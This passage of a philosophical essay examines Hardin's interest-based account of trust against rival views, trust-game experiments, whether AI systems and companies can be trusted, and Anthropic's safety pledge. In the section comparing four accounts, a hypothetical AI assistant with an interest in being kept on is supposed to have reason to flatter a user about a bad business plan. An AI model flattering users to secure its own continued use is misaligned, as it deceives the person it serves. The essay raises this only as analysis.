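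Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups* that Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups, so Tallant's example, which involves individuals, is a safer test. Alice promises to water her friend Ethel's plants while Ethel is away. Another friend, Alistair, then makes the same offer, and Ethel accepts his instead because he has been having a bad time and needs a reason to leave the house. She does not distrust Alice. If Alice asked, "Don't you trust me?", Ethel could honestly say that she did.

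Tallant revises the definitions of both trust and distrust. Under the revision, a person distrusts someone only if reservations about whether she can rely on him keep her from doing so. She can trust someone without relying on him if she believes she could rely on him to meet his commitment if the occasion arose. The revision doesn't affect Hawley's argument against Hardin, since the honourable opponent still has no commitment to help her.

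By 2022 Tallant had found a case that the fix does not cover. Elizabeth has ordered food for an important work dinner. After it is too late to order elsewhere, a friend tells her that the company means well but has a terrible record. She firmly believes that the food will not arrive, but she carries on with her plans and hopes that it will. According to Tallant, she still relies on the company to meet a commitment she knows it has, so Hawley's account implies that she still trusts it.

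Tallant's example fails as he tells it. He reports that Hawley, following Holton, took reliance to be incompatible with an outright belief that the other person will not do the thing. Elizabeth believes the company will not deliver, so in Hawley's sense she has stopped relying on it. The objection works again if the example is changed slightly. Suppose she thinks there is a three in ten chance that the food will come, and lays the table in case it does. She hasn't ruled out delivery and is acting on the supposition that it will happen, yet she hardly trusts the company. Hawley's definition therefore needs some degree of confidence as well as reliance, and Hardin's account already included that.

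In another of Tallant's cases, a criminal blackmails a man called Smith into agreeing to rob a shop. A detective who has never met Smith learns of this and plans her operation around the robbery. She believes that he has a commitment to rob the shop and relies on him to meet it, but if he backs out, he has not betrayed her. Hawley cannot exclude the case by requiring a commitment to the truster, because she thinks a parent who relies on his daughter's friend to drive her home trusts the friend, even though the friend promised only the daughter. Noonan's condition would exclude it, since the detective expects Smith to act from fear of the blackmailer, but would not exclude a similar case in which Smith is proud of always keeping his word to other criminals. The parent perhaps has some standing to complain if the commitment is broken, but the detective has none, much as Holton's confidence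 trickster had no right to the old man's money.

Tallant's fourth case seems weaker. A gambler bets everything he has on a runner, the outsider in a final, who has declared himself committed to winning. The gambler does not trust him to win, but "committed" here most naturally means determined, and a determined runner who tries his hardest and comes last has not broken his word.

Tallant proposes replacing commitment with obligation. On his account, A trusts B to do X if she believes that B ought to do it and that B would do it if called upon. Hawley had already rejected obligation because of a case set in the Wild West. Two armed strangers meet in a desert where everyone knows there are no rules. Each has an obligation not to shoot the other, but neither has committed to holding fire. Hawley says that it would be inappropriate for either to trust or distrust the other about this, and that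 a man who shot would show many vices but not untrustworthiness. Tallant replies that this point concerns only when trust is appropriate. In his view, if one stranger believes that the other ought not to shoot and relies on him not to, he trusts him, even if unwisely.

"Ought" also has a predictive sense, as in "a sound ladder ought to take my weight." Tallant uses this sense to recognise a non-moral kind of trust, which one stranger might have in the other after noticing that he has not fired yet and is probably willing to talk. A customer who has only calculated her supplier's incentives could also trust him in this sense. But this concession would do little to help Hardin, because people trust their ladders in the same way.

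### Trust without reliance

Kelsall draws a more radical lesson from cases like Hilary's. In his original version of the cat-sitting story, Sarah has two equally suitable friends, Tom and Anna, and asks Tom because he lives on her street, while Anna lives in the next town. Sarah trusts them both but relies only on Tom. Kelsall concludes that trust is the belief that someone would keep a commitment if one relied on him to do so, and that it is therefore not a kind of reliance. He calls acting on such a commitment "trusting reliance", which is roughly what Hawley defined as trust.

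He also argues that trusting reliance can exist without trust. Sam's wife has been unfaithful and promises to change. He has serious doubts, but he decides not to check on her because checking would stop them from getting back to how they were. If relying on her were enough for trust, he would trust her from the day he made this decision, when his doubts are greatest. His trust seems instead to return slowly as his doubts fade. Kelsall cites psychological studies in which people who stayed with unfaithful partners gave reasons such as their children or their religion, and treated the urge to monitor a partner as a measure of how little they trusted him. These studies record how people describe their trust, which is a reasonable guide to what they mean by the word.

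The same distinction allows someone to trust a person she is monitoring. Kelsall imagines a regulator that must treat three organisations alike. It knows that two would behave well without supervision, but it inspects all three closely because of the third. Kelsall says the regulator trusts the two good organisations but does not place trusting reliance in them.

The argument from betrayal and the collapse argument both need the premise that trust differs from mere reliance. If Kelsall is right, this premise is true but does not count against Hardin, because trust is a belief, and a belief differs from an action or a plan whatever the belief is about. Kelsall reads Hardin as holding that trust is a judgement about what the trustee would do if one relied on him, so Hardin too distinguishes trust from reliance. For example, a customer can judge that her supplier takes her interests seriously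 and still order elsewhere because the postage is cheaper.

Critics would then have to restate the collapse argument as a comparison between beliefs, claiming that the customer's belief about her supplier's interests supports only strategic reliance, while trust supports something more. Pointing out that nobody trusts an alarm clock isn't enough to show that there is something more.

Kelsall also links betrayal to commitment. On his view, people become open to betrayal when they rely on a commitment that the other person has accepted, whether or not they believe it will be kept. Sam's wife would betray him by having another affair, even if he had never come to trust her again. Noonan describes a broken commitment that nobody was relying on. Out of kindness, a host lets a fragile friend bring the drinks to a party, though the host could easily buy them himself. If the friend brings nothing,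 the host will be disappointed in him as a person, but will hardly have been betrayed. Both cases suggest that these reactions depend more on what the other person undertook to do than on what anyone believed about that person.

Hardin could use this to answer the argument from betrayal. He could say that trust is a belief about another person's interests, and that betrayal is a wrong done to people who rely on an accepted commitment, so we should not expect a theory of trust to explain betrayal. Kelsall would reject this, because he puts the commitment into the content of the trusting belief. The answer is consistent, but it limits what Hardin's account can explain. The customer could use the account to judge when to expect honest dealing, but she would need a different theory to work out what her supplier owes her.

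## What a concept of trust should explain

In his 2006 book *Trust*, which Nickel quotes, Hardin set two conditions for a useful concept of trust. Social scientists should be able to explain trust by "some central concern or motivation" of the people involved, and then use trust to explain behaviour and institutions. He did not think a theory of trust also had to say what people owe one another. This view gives him a general reply to his critics, who test accounts of trust by intuitions about cases. If the concept is meant to explain how people manage to cooperate, intuitions about Francesca or the sexist employer matter less.

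Hardin did not develop the argument in detail, but Nickel does. He calls the first condition the input condition and the second the output condition. Suppose a customer in a town without courts needs flour, so she pays a miller in advance. Her need explains why she relies on him, which satisfies the input condition. If he delivers, they may start to trade regularly. If he cheats her, she and her neighbours may start demanding deposits. Either way, her reliance helps explain a practice, which satisfies the output condition.

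Nickel accepts the conditions because people widely regard trust as important for understanding society. Trust could hardly have that importance if needs such as food and shelter did not normally lead to it, or if it did not lead to practices and institutions. A philosopher whose account does not meet the conditions would have to explain why trust still belongs in social philosophy, or why it only appears to matter. Nickel applies the conditions only to social explanation, so a psychologist studying how children develop might want a different concept.

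Coleman's account passes this test easily because it does not restrict the truster's motives. One might worry that the account is uninformative, since saying that trust is whatever leads people to rely on others sounds like saying that food is whatever nourishes us. Nickel replies that the broad view leaves the possible motives open so that researchers can find out which ones operate, and isn't meant as a definition of this kind.

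But then the motives provide most of the explanation. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones agrees that a concept of trust must support generalisations, and she uses this requirement against broad accounts. If trust is just reliance, she argues, it covers too mixed a class of cases to explain much. Suppose we know only that a hundred customers rely on their suppliers. We can't predict what they will do if the town dismisses its inspectors, since some were counting on the inspectors and others on the suppliers.

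### La Salle and the Illinois

Nickel's main example comes from the historian Francis Parkman. The French explorer La Salle rounded a point in a river and saw about eighty Illinois dwellings on the two banks. He lined up his eight canoes across the stream, his men exchanged their paddles for weapons, and the current carried them into the middle of the camp. La Salle jumped ashore and made no friendly sign, because the Illinois might have taken it for fear. Two chiefs then came forward with a calumet, a ceremonial pipe signifying peace, while another man restrained the young warriors who were aiming arrows from the far bank. La Salle held up his own calumet. Soon the French were sitting in the camp and their hosts were feeding them by hand.

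Both sides took a serious risk, since the Illinois could have poisoned the food and the French could have opened fire. On Coleman's account, each side trusted the other. If regular trade had followed, trust would help explain it. If the meeting had gone badly and they had later exchanged hostages, as people often did at the time, the failure of trust would help explain that.

Defenders of accounts like Baier's can deny that La Salle and the Illinois trusted each other, but then trust plays no part in explaining how the trade or the hostage-taking began. If they say instead that there was trust, they must credit armed strangers with optimism about each other's good will. Nothing in Parkman's description suggests such optimism, and neither side had much reason for it, since a pipe shown once is some evidence of peaceful intentions but weak evidence of good character.

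The first option seems easier to accept than Nickel suggests. He admits that each side's willingness to rely on the other would still explain what happened, even if nobody called it trust. A defender of Baier could say that the trade began with mere reliance and that trust came later, as it does in many business relationships. Nickel answers that cooperation seems to form the same way whether or not people are optimistic about each other's good will. If so, the narrow concept doesn't identify anything that helps explain cooperation.

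This answer would also damage Hardin's account. Nickel points out that each side at the river could expect retaliation if it attacked, and could also foresee many later occasions when cooperation would be useful. Suppose the Illinois let the French land because they think the French will want to keep dealing with them, while a second village downstream lets the French land because it thinks the French fear its archers. On Hardin's account, only the first village could be trusting the French. If trade develops equally well in both places, Hardin's restriction on motives explains no more than Baier's does, and Coleman's account does better by Hardin's own test.

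Hardin could reply that trade would develop less well if the Frenchman only feared the villagers' arrows than if he wanted to return next spring. Wanting to return gives him a reason to tell them that his kettles leak, and fear alone may not. That is a good reply, but Baier could make a similar one, since a Frenchman who wishes the villagers well has a reason to tell them even if he never plans to return.

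### Narrower accounts under the same test

Nickel does not think every narrow account fails. Baier held that infants trust their parents from the start, and that without some such innate trust "it would appear a miracle that trust ever occurs". Children can tell accidental failures from deliberate ones in their second or third year, so they may have a rough grasp of competence and good will by then. If adults keep some of this readiness to expect good will, it could help explain why strangers cooperate before any institutions protect them.

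Nickel compares such optimism to a wind that blows people towards relying on one another. Optimism explains why people sometimes rely on others more than the evidence warrants, but they also rely on others when that optimism fades, because they have reasons to. He thinks an account of trust should include those reasons.

He also considers a distinction that some psychologists draw between trust and confidence. *Risk and Trust* (Nickel and Vaesen 2012) quotes a version in which confidence is a belief, based on experience or evidence, that something will happen as expected, while trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one judges that their intentions or values are similar to one's own. This usage is awkward for Hardin because, on his account, a customer who has dealt with her supplier for ten years has the best grounds for trust, but in the psychologists' terms she might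 only be confident.

The view that does best on Nickel's test is that a truster expects her dependence to give the other person a reason to act. In his example, Britta names Leif as a referee on a job application and expects him to respond because she is counting on him. This kind of expectation can lead people to cooperate even without a track record. It is also plausible that the two sides at the river had such an expectation, since each used a pipe to invite the other's reliance, and either might have felt betrayed if the other had attacked during the meal.

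Nickel adds that the view covers enough cases only if the trusted person's reason can be selfish. Leif may write the reference to protect his reputation, to keep his relationship with Britta or to avoid a penalty. Nickel is even inclined to include George's wish to keep his enemies close. A customer can then trust a supplier who responds to her reliance because he wants her next order. Faulkner's stricter version, which requires the supplier's reason to be her dependence itself, would lose much of the explanatory advantage.

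In earlier work, Nickel rejected the claim that trust always requires this expectation, because it conflicted with his intuitions about cases. He has not withdrawn that objection. Although he has done more with Hardin's test than any other philosopher, he does not give up his judgements about cases because of it.

### Dutch, French and arthritis

Another of Nickel's reasons for caution about intuitions is that speakers of different languages may not share them. A Dutch speaker can use *vertrouwen* for both "trust" and "rely on", and *betrouwbaarheid* for both "trustworthiness" and "reliability". French speakers can use *faire confiance* for both verbs and *fiable* for both "trustworthy" and "reliable". Simpson's *The Value of Trust* (2023) repeats a related observation from Faulkner, Domenicucci and Holton that French, Italian and Latin have no construction corresponding to "A trusts B to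 do X". Most of the debate about Hardin concerns trust of that form.

Vocabulary is weak evidence, though. English speakers use "know" where the French choose between *savoir* and *connaître*, but they can still tell knowing Paris from knowing that Paris is in France. Similarly, Dutch speakers presumably don't feel betrayed when an alarm clock stops. Nickel claims only that the distinction is less obvious in Dutch and French than in English. His point weakens arguments based on how English sentences sound more than arguments based on how people react when someone lets them down.

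Even if social scientists find a broad concept more useful, it doesn't follow that everyone else has been using the word wrongly. Nickel discusses an analogy with arthritis, made famous by the philosopher Tyler Burge. A patient who thinks she has arthritis in her thigh is mistaken, because arthritis affects only joints, even if her own understanding of the word doesn't rule it out. Perhaps social scientists could correct philosophers about Francesca in the same way.

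Nickel rejects the analogy for two reasons. Unlike doctors on arthritis, economists, psychologists and political scientists disagree about trust, so it is unclear whose usage would settle the matter. Trust is also a politically important idea, like democracy or legitimacy, and experts alone do not decide what those words mean. He concludes that explanatory usefulness should count in an account's favour without being decisive. Other things being equal, an account should restrict motives as little as possible. Hardin's critics can accept this but deny that other things are equal.

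Cohen (2023), in *Trust as an intrinsic good, moral reason to trust*, wants a concept of trust to explain why people have a moral reason to trust one another, apart from any benefits. His answer is that relying on someone's commitment shows respect for him as a person who can keep commitments. Levi, Hardin's co-author, said that trusting is neither a virtue nor a vice. Cohen thinks she said this because she treated trust as an expectation about what someone will do. He complains that on such views the trusted person may not know he is involved. That is only partly fair to Hardin. Hardin's supplier has to value his dealings with the customer, though he need never have agreed to anything.

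People use "trust" for feelings, beliefs, decisions, actions and relationships, and Simpson thinks it foolish to look for one definition that fits them all. He proposes that these uses grew from a common root, reliance on other people's free cooperation. Relying on people you have threatened, deceived or manipulated is not trust in this root sense, because they don't cooperate freely. A supplier who delivers because he wants another order does cooperate freely, so relying on him counts, even if it lacks the warmth of trust between friends.

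### Cooperation without trust

Trust may not explain all cooperation. In *Cooperation without trust?*, Cook, Hardin and Levi (2005) argue that a society can function well without trust, and they devote chapters to institutional alternatives to trust and to designing organisations for reliability. According to the book's description on SlugBooks, business partners need not trust each other if the state enforces their contracts, and an employer who monitors a worker can give him great responsibility without necessarily trusting him. Distrust may even do more good than trust, because it leads people to build institutions that reduce their risks.

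This is consistent with the output condition, which requires trust to explain some cooperation but not all of it. However, it weakens the dilemma about La Salle. If people often cooperate without trust in Hardin's sense, it is no objection to Baier that they also cooperate without trust in hers. She could say that the people who met at the river cooperated without trust, as Hardin said of the monitored worker.

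Hardin agreed with his critics that some reliance on incentives is not trust. An employer who counts on monitoring relies on the worker strategically, because he expects the worker's incentives to make him do his job. Cook, Hardin and Levi say in their book that the employer need not trust the worker. They make a similar point about managers who are paid in shares. Such a manager gains when the other shareholders gain, but he need not consider what any of them wants beyond a higher share price, so their interests merely coincide. Hardin disagreed with his critics about one incentive, the wish to keep a relationship going, and he needs to explain why that incentive is different.

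An example from Nickel and Vaesen suggests an answer. A client hiring a company to dredge a harbour can study the risks, choose the methods itself, take out insurance and monitor each stage of the work. Each step makes the client depend less on the company's judgement, so it needs to trust the company less. Alternatively, the client can leave the company to choose suitable methods and follow the rules. Nickel and Vaesen include the company's wish to protect its future reputation among the reasons for trusting it in this way. This selfish motive supports trust because the client leaves decisions to the company. A client that monitors every stage also relies on a selfish motive, but it leaves the company little to decide.

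On this view, a wish to keep a relationship going is special because it can guide someone in matters nobody has specified, as when the supplier warns his customer about the storm. Monitoring cannot easily do that, and it has other drawbacks. Simpson notes that threats stop working once people find a way round them, and that someone has to spend time watching and punishing instead of producing anything.

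Institutions might also make people less honest. Goodin (2000), in *Trusting individuals versus trusting institutions*, used a simple model to ask how much private virtue public enforcement would have to destroy before a society would be better off without it. Some invented numbers show how such a calculation can go. Suppose that 70 traders in 100 keep their contracts without any courts, and that courts would make 60 per cent of the others comply. With courts, 88 traders keep their contracts. Now suppose that the courts also turn a fraction *m* of the honest traders into people who comply only under the same pressure as the rest. The number who comply is then

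70(1 − *m*) + 0.6(30 + 70*m*) = 88 − 28*m*.

This falls below 70 only if *m* is more than 9/14, that is, if the courts corrupt more than 45 of the 70 honest traders. A society could therefore lose a good deal of private virtue and still gain from enforcement, at least if we count only kept contracts and ignore the cost of the courts.

### Whether interest explains enough

Hardin's account may also fail his own test by explaining too little. Hardin claims that most trustworthiness comes from an interest in continuing a relationship. In an article on trustworthiness and moral character, Simpson objects that people's rational pursuit of their own interests, in response to outside rewards and penalties, cannot explain many socially important kinds of trustworthiness. He thinks moral character plausibly explains some of them. Anderson (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, reports a broader doubt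 among many theorists, who think that a model of purely self-interested people cannot explain most social phenomena without adding motives such as ethical values, altruism and a desire for status.

If a supplier who is about to retire still sends his customer sound goods, he must have some reason other than her future business. Hardin could explain this by the supplier's honest character, but he thought honest character was a much rarer basis for trust than encapsulated interest. He and Simpson therefore disagree about how common such suppliers are.

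Hardin (2004) observed that in a small, close society a person cooperates both because he is morally committed to the group and because he wants to avoid sanctions. Either motive might have been enough, so his neighbours cannot tell from his behaviour which one moved him. Separating the two motives requires observing people who deal with each other only once and have nothing to gain by being honest.

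Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) explain why people who cooperate with someone they won't meet again are a problem for theories based on self-interest. According to both economic and evolutionary theories, whether two people will meet again should matter a great deal. If they are unrelated and nobody will hear what they did, only future dealings could make up for a gain that one of them passes up today. Yet in experiments, people regularly cooperate without any prospect of future dealings.

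### Five dollars and a stranger

The best-known experiment of this kind is the Trust Game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995. Their players were anonymous strangers who played together only once. Nickel writes that people often cooperate even in one-off versions of such games, citing a 2011 meta-analysis by Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin.

Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, describe a simpler version that they have used in many studies. A participant receives $5 and can keep it or give it to a stranger. If she gives it away, the experimenters turn it into $20, and the stranger either returns $10 or keeps everything. In two early studies, Fetchenhauer and Dunning also asked participants how likely the stranger was to return the money, and what chance of winning they would need to stake $5 on a gamble that paid $10.

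| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance that the stranger would return money | 45% | 59% |
| Average chance of winning required for the gamble | 62% | 75% |
| Participants whose estimate was at least as high as the chance they required | 30% | 30% |
| Participants who gave the $5 away | 64% | 56% |
| Participants who returned money when given the choice | 79% | 90% |

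Giving away $5 for a chance of getting $10 back pays on average if that chance is above one half. At the first study's average estimate of 45 per cent, a participant could expect to get back only $4.50. But 79 per cent of participants returned money, so she could actually expect $7.90. About twice as many people gave the money away as their own estimates justified, and most of them made a profit.

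The bottom row supports Simpson. Those participants had no relationship to continue, yet most gave up $10 they could have kept. The sums were small, however, and Dunning and colleagues report that people returned money less often when the decision to trust was completely private. Some participants may have wanted the good opinion Pettit describes. Others may have acted from a habit formed in longer relationships, where honesty served their interests. Self-interest might then explain how they acquired the habit, but they had no current interest of the kind Hardin's truster looks for.

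Dunning and colleagues tested some selfish and unselfish explanations for giving the money away. Complete privacy did not make people less willing to give, so they were probably not trying to impress anyone. Concern for the stranger's income does not seem to explain it either. People were no keener to bet on a coin toss that would pay both them and another person $10 if they won than on one that paid only them.

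The experimenters then compared the Trust Game with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time. In both games, a player who chose the safe option received $5. If she took the risk and her partner cooperated, each received $10. If he did not cooperate, he received $15 and she received nothing. They gave both games, ten to fifteen minutes apart, to 121 students in one study and 97 in another. In the Trust Game, 63 and 56 per cent took the risk, compared with only 31 and 36 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma.

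The students were somewhat more hopeful about their partners in the Trust Game. They put the chance of cooperation at 44 and 49 per cent, against 39 and 34 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. Dunning and colleagues say that this greater optimism explains only part of the difference. They admit that their second game was not a true prisoner's dilemma, because a player whose partner cooperated did better by cooperating too. When the researchers told the students that the two situations were largely equivalent, many looked puzzled and went back through their questionnaires. Other people who had read the instructions compared the prisoner's dilemma to poker or roulette, and the Trust Game to doing someone a favour.

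Dunning and colleagues conclude that people hand over the money largely because they think they should. In particular, people seem reluctant to suggest that a stranger is dishonest. Simpson gives an everyday example of the same pressure. If a visitor asks a passer-by the way to the station, thanks him, and then asks the woman next to him the same question, the visitor insults the passer-by.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people decide whether to rely on others just by estimating the odds. They are less of a problem for Hardin, because the game is designed to remove the interest on which he thought trust depends. He could say that most of these participants did not trust the stranger and only acted as if they did. The results also don't fit his critics' descriptions of trust very well, since someone who thinks a stranger will probably keep her money is not optimistic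 about his good will. The experiment may be mostly about good manners rather than trust.

### Chance, fines and contracts

Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser (2004) compared reliance on a person with reliance on chance. They asked people how likely a good result would have to be before they would take a risk. People required better odds when another person would decide the result than when chance would. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called this betrayal aversion, since losing money to a person seems to hurt more than losing it to bad luck.

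This appears to conflict with what Dunning and colleagues found, because their participants accepted worse odds from a stranger than they required from a gamble. The difference may come from what the experimenters asked people to do. Naming the lowest acceptable odds draws attention to the possibility of betrayal, while refusing to hand over the money comes closer to an insult. In both cases people treat a person differently from a lottery, which Hardin could also accept, since on his account nobody trusts a lottery.

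Two further experiments concern incentives. In a game run by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach (2003), some investors could threaten to fine a partner who returned too little. Partners returned less when an investor made the threat than when an investor could have made it but chose not to. The threat gave them a selfish reason to return more, but it also showed them how the investor regarded them. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan (2002) found that people who had cooperated under a binding contract tended to credit the contract rather than each other, which left them less ready to trust once the contract was gone.

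These two studies count against Nickel's suggestion that people's reasons for relying on others make no difference to the cooperation that follows, but not against Hardin, who also denied that contracts and monitoring amount to trust. Both studies compare trust with an outside penalty, and Hardin and his critics already agree about penalties. To test the point on which they disagree, an experimenter would have to compare two partners with equally good records, and tell participants that one had been honest because he wanted them to choose him again and the other because he cared about their welfare.

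If participants left more to the second partner's discretion, or resented him more when he cheated, Hardin's account would group together two attitudes with different effects. He could still call both trust and say that one is deeper, as people do with friendships. If participants treated the two partners alike, his critics could still say that they have more reason to resent the second. The result would show whether the distinction affects how people cooperate, but not which of the two attitudes should be called trust.

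## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

On Hardin's account, a customer can trust a supplier who is honest because he wants her business, but she could not trust a machine that did the same work. In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, Hardin wrote that he would not "trust a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover his interests and try to serve them, though he might come to rely on it heavily (quoted in Hatherley 2020, *Limits of trust in medical AI*).

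The automaton example counts against the collapse argument more heavily than Kant's walk does. Kant paid no attention to his neighbours, whereas the automaton monitors its owner all day. If she stops eating meat, it changes the shopping list. Because it adjusts whenever her interests change, it passes the test that separates encapsulated from coincident interests. Hardin still called her attitude reliance, so he must have thought that a trustee needs something besides being ready to adjust.

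Trust may require a trustee with interests of its own. The supplier warns his customer about the storm because he would lose something if she left, whereas the automaton would send the same warning but lose nothing if she sold it. Alternatively, trust may require a trustee that can choose. Hardin wrote that a trustee must "deliberately take my interests into account because they are mine", and a machine that can only follow its program arguably does nothing deliberately.

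On Hardin's definition, the automaton's lack of interests is enough to exclude it, because its owner's interests can't be among its own if it has none. Hardin may not have needed its lack of choice as well. A man who could never bring himself to cheat his sister has, in a sense, no choice about it, and he didn't choose the upbringing that made him this way, yet people trust him all the more. So if programming rules out trust, the reason can't simply be that somebody else gave the automaton its aims.

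Suppose engineers build a machine to do the supplier's job. They give it 10 points for each honest delivery and 60 for cheating, and program it to collect as many points as it can. If there is a 90 per cent chance of another order after each honest delivery, the machine will deal honestly, by the same calculation that applied to the supplier. Whether it has an interest in honesty depends on whether points can be good for it. A thermostat also keeps a room at the temperature its designers intended, and nobody thinks a warm room is good for the thermostat. We can work out from Hardin's account what follows if points can be good for the machine and what follows if they can't, but the account doesn't settle whether they can.

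### Reliable but not trustworthy

Several philosophers of AI have used the dispute about trust to argue that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. Hatherley contrasts a thief, who relies on a homeowner to leave for work at nine, with a patient in chronic pain, who goes to his doctor of fifteen years. In Hatherley's view, a patient who depends on an AI system is more like the thief.

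Hatherley gives two arguments. The first is that Hardin, Baier and Jones all require the trustee to have certain motives, while AI systems "lack motivation entirely". The second draws on Nickel and Vaesen's suggestion that trusting someone includes judging that they ought to do what they are trusted to do. If an AI system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people will blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital, but it would be odd to blame the system. Hatherley concludes that trusting an AI system is like trusting the sun to rise.

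He asserts the premise about motivation without arguing for it, and it was easier to accept in 2020, when his examples were programs that read retinal scans and predicted hospital readmissions. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, writes that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023, and that they can now browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A system that tries another route when the first one fails behaves as though it wanted something. The sun is therefore no longer a good comparison, although this behavior doesn't prove that the system has the kind of motives Baier or Jones had in mind.

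The argument from blame is stronger because it would apply even to a machine with motives. But it may require more responsibility than trust needs. Parents trust a six-year-old to hold her little brother's hand in a car park, and they would not hold her fully responsible if she let go. Trust may need only some degree of responsibility, but Hatherley does not say how much.

His practical worry is that if an AI system becomes more accurate than doctors, they ought to defer to it, and a patient's treatment will then depend on something the patient cannot trust. He accepts that instruments like stethoscopes cause no such problem, since the patient trusts the doctor who interprets them. One could say the same of an AI system as long as the doctor can tell when it has gone wrong. If the doctor can't, less of the treatment depends on her judgment than the patient thinks.

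In 2020, Mark Ryan reached the same conclusion as Hatherley by sorting accounts of trust into three groups. Affective accounts like Baier's don't fit AI systems because they have no feelings towards anyone, and normative accounts don't fit because nobody can hold the systems responsible. Ryan thought that AI systems do satisfy rational accounts, on which a truster predicts what someone will do and judges whether relying on them is worthwhile, but he argued that these accounts describe only reliance. This is the collapse argument again, and Hardin can answer it by pointing to the automaton.

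Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò replied to Hatherley that trust need not be modelled on relations between people. On their view, a doctor trusts a medical AI system when she relies on it with little monitoring or control. This distinguishes her from a colleague who checks every result. But the woman who sets her alarm for six doesn't get up in the night to check the clock, so on this view she trusts it too. Those who side with Baier would say that the account therefore loses the distinction between trust and reliance.

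Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues deliberately use the word "trust" more broadly in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind. They ask when a user has good grounds for confidence in an assistant's competence and in its alignment, which is roughly its tendency to act in line with her interests and values. The question about alignment is close to the one Hardin's truster asks about her supplier, except that the assistant need not have interests of its own. This seems the right question for someone deciding whether to let an assistant book her holidays, even if we would call her confidence in it reliance rather than trust.

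Hatherley would prefer engineers and regulators to call AI "reliable" rather than "trustworthy". He thinks the European Union's expert group on AI made a conceptual mistake when it published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and notes that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the group, has suggested the same. Hatherley may be right about the word, but engineers would have the same work to do whichever word is used.

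### What the four accounts would require

Hatherley treats Hardin, Baier and Jones as agreeing about AI systems. They do agree about the systems he had in mind, but each would require something different of a more capable system before it could be trusted, and Hawley's requirement would differ from all three.

| Account | What an AI system would need in order to be trusted | What would not be enough |
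|---|---|---|
| Hardin | An interest of its own in taking the user's interests seriously, usually because it wants their dealings to continue | A program that finds out her interests and serves them |
| Baier | Good will towards the user | Dependable habits that happen to benefit her |
| Jones | Competence, and a disposition to treat her counting on it as a compelling reason to act | The ability to predict what she expects |
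| Hawley | A commitment of its own to do the thing in question | A commitment that binds only the company that runs it |

Hardin's row depends most directly on whether an AI system can have interests. Suppose an assistant has an interest in continuing to work for a particular user. She could then trust it, in Hardin's sense, with anything whose neglect would make her stop using it. But if she shows it a bad business plan and would rather hear that the plan is good, the same interest gives the assistant a reason to flatter her. The automaton, which has no interest in being kept, would tell her the truth if the truth served her better, so it may be the better one to rely on even though she could not trust it in Hardin's sense.

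It is also unclear whether an AI system can have good will, since wishing someone well seems to require caring how things go for her. A system that bought flour for the village shop might choose the cleaner mill every time without wanting anything.

Jones's condition is harder to judge, because AI assistants seem able to take into account that someone is counting on them. If a traveller says she will buy a non-refundable ticket based on an assistant's answer about visas, the assistant can check the embassy's rules again before it replies. If treating her reliance as a reason means no more than letting it guide one's conduct in this way, the assistant meets part of Jones's condition. But reasons may exist only for someone to whom something matters, which brings back the question about interests.

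Hawley's account has no condition about motives, so it can set that question aside, but it does require a commitment. Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant tells a patient it will message her when her prescription is ready, and no message comes. Most people would say the pharmacy had let her down. The assistant's words express the pharmacy's commitment, just as a card on a shop door that says "Back at two" expresses the shopkeeper's. To have a commitment of its own, the assistant would have to be capable of owing her something, and Hatherley's argument from blame is a good reason to doubt that present systems are. If he is right, the patient can still trust the pharmacy in Hawley's sense, but not the assistant.

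### Trusting a company

Hawley doubted that this makes sense either. Bennett sets out Hawley's two reasons, one about believing what groups say and the other about resenting what they do.

When one person tells another something, he vouches for it and invites her to trust him. Hawley thought that an organisation does not choose its words freely in this way, because internal procedures produce its statements. We can treat those statements as evidence, like the reading on a gauge. Bennett answers with a factory that may be polluting a river. A neighbour can test the water herself, study the figures that the company gives the regulator, or believe the company's public statement. If she believes the statement, then like a person, and unlike a gauge, the company can mislead her by what it chooses to say.

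Hawley argued that people who seem to resent an organisation really resent some of its members, or the social arrangements behind it. Bennett has some sympathy with this. Many people were furious with BP after its Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which killed eleven workers, but the company could not feel their pain, and its negligence was hardly a personal slight to them. Bennett also reports replies to both points, including survey evidence that people in Britain are often angry with banks and not just with bankers, and he leaves the question open.

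Bennett thinks we can trust groups either way, because resentment is not what separates trust from reliance. A corrupt politician can rely on weak courts to let him off without trusting them. Someone who dislikes the drug industry's motives can rely on its desire for profit to produce a vaccine quickly, without trusting the industry. In his view, trusting someone means being confident that they understand their commitments and will act on them. If a woman expects her colleague to work hard only because he craves recognition, she is predicting his behavior from his character. If she expects it because he thinks the work is important and knows how to do it well, she trusts him. By this standard, the customer who has worked out that cheating would be unprofitable for her supplier is only predicting what the supplier will do.

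On Bennett's account, a trustee must be able to take on commitments, carry them out, and respond to reasons that others offer. Companies sign contracts, usually know what the contracts require, and sometimes change course when people argue with them. We also can't always replace trust in a company with trust in its staff. A customer can remain confident in a company after its entire staff has changed, and she can think well of everyone in an office while doubting that the office will ever get anything done.

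That seems enough to answer Hawley, at least for organisations with settled procedures. Bennett does not claim that a group without them, such as a crowd at a fair, can be trusted. His three capacities also give a rough test for an AI system. Such a system can plainly respond to reasons in some sense and carry out many tasks, so if it fails the test, it fails because it cannot take on commitments.

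### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI developers have made public commitments about safety, and one of them, Anthropic, recently withdrew part of its own. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. The policy matched safeguards to levels of capability, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

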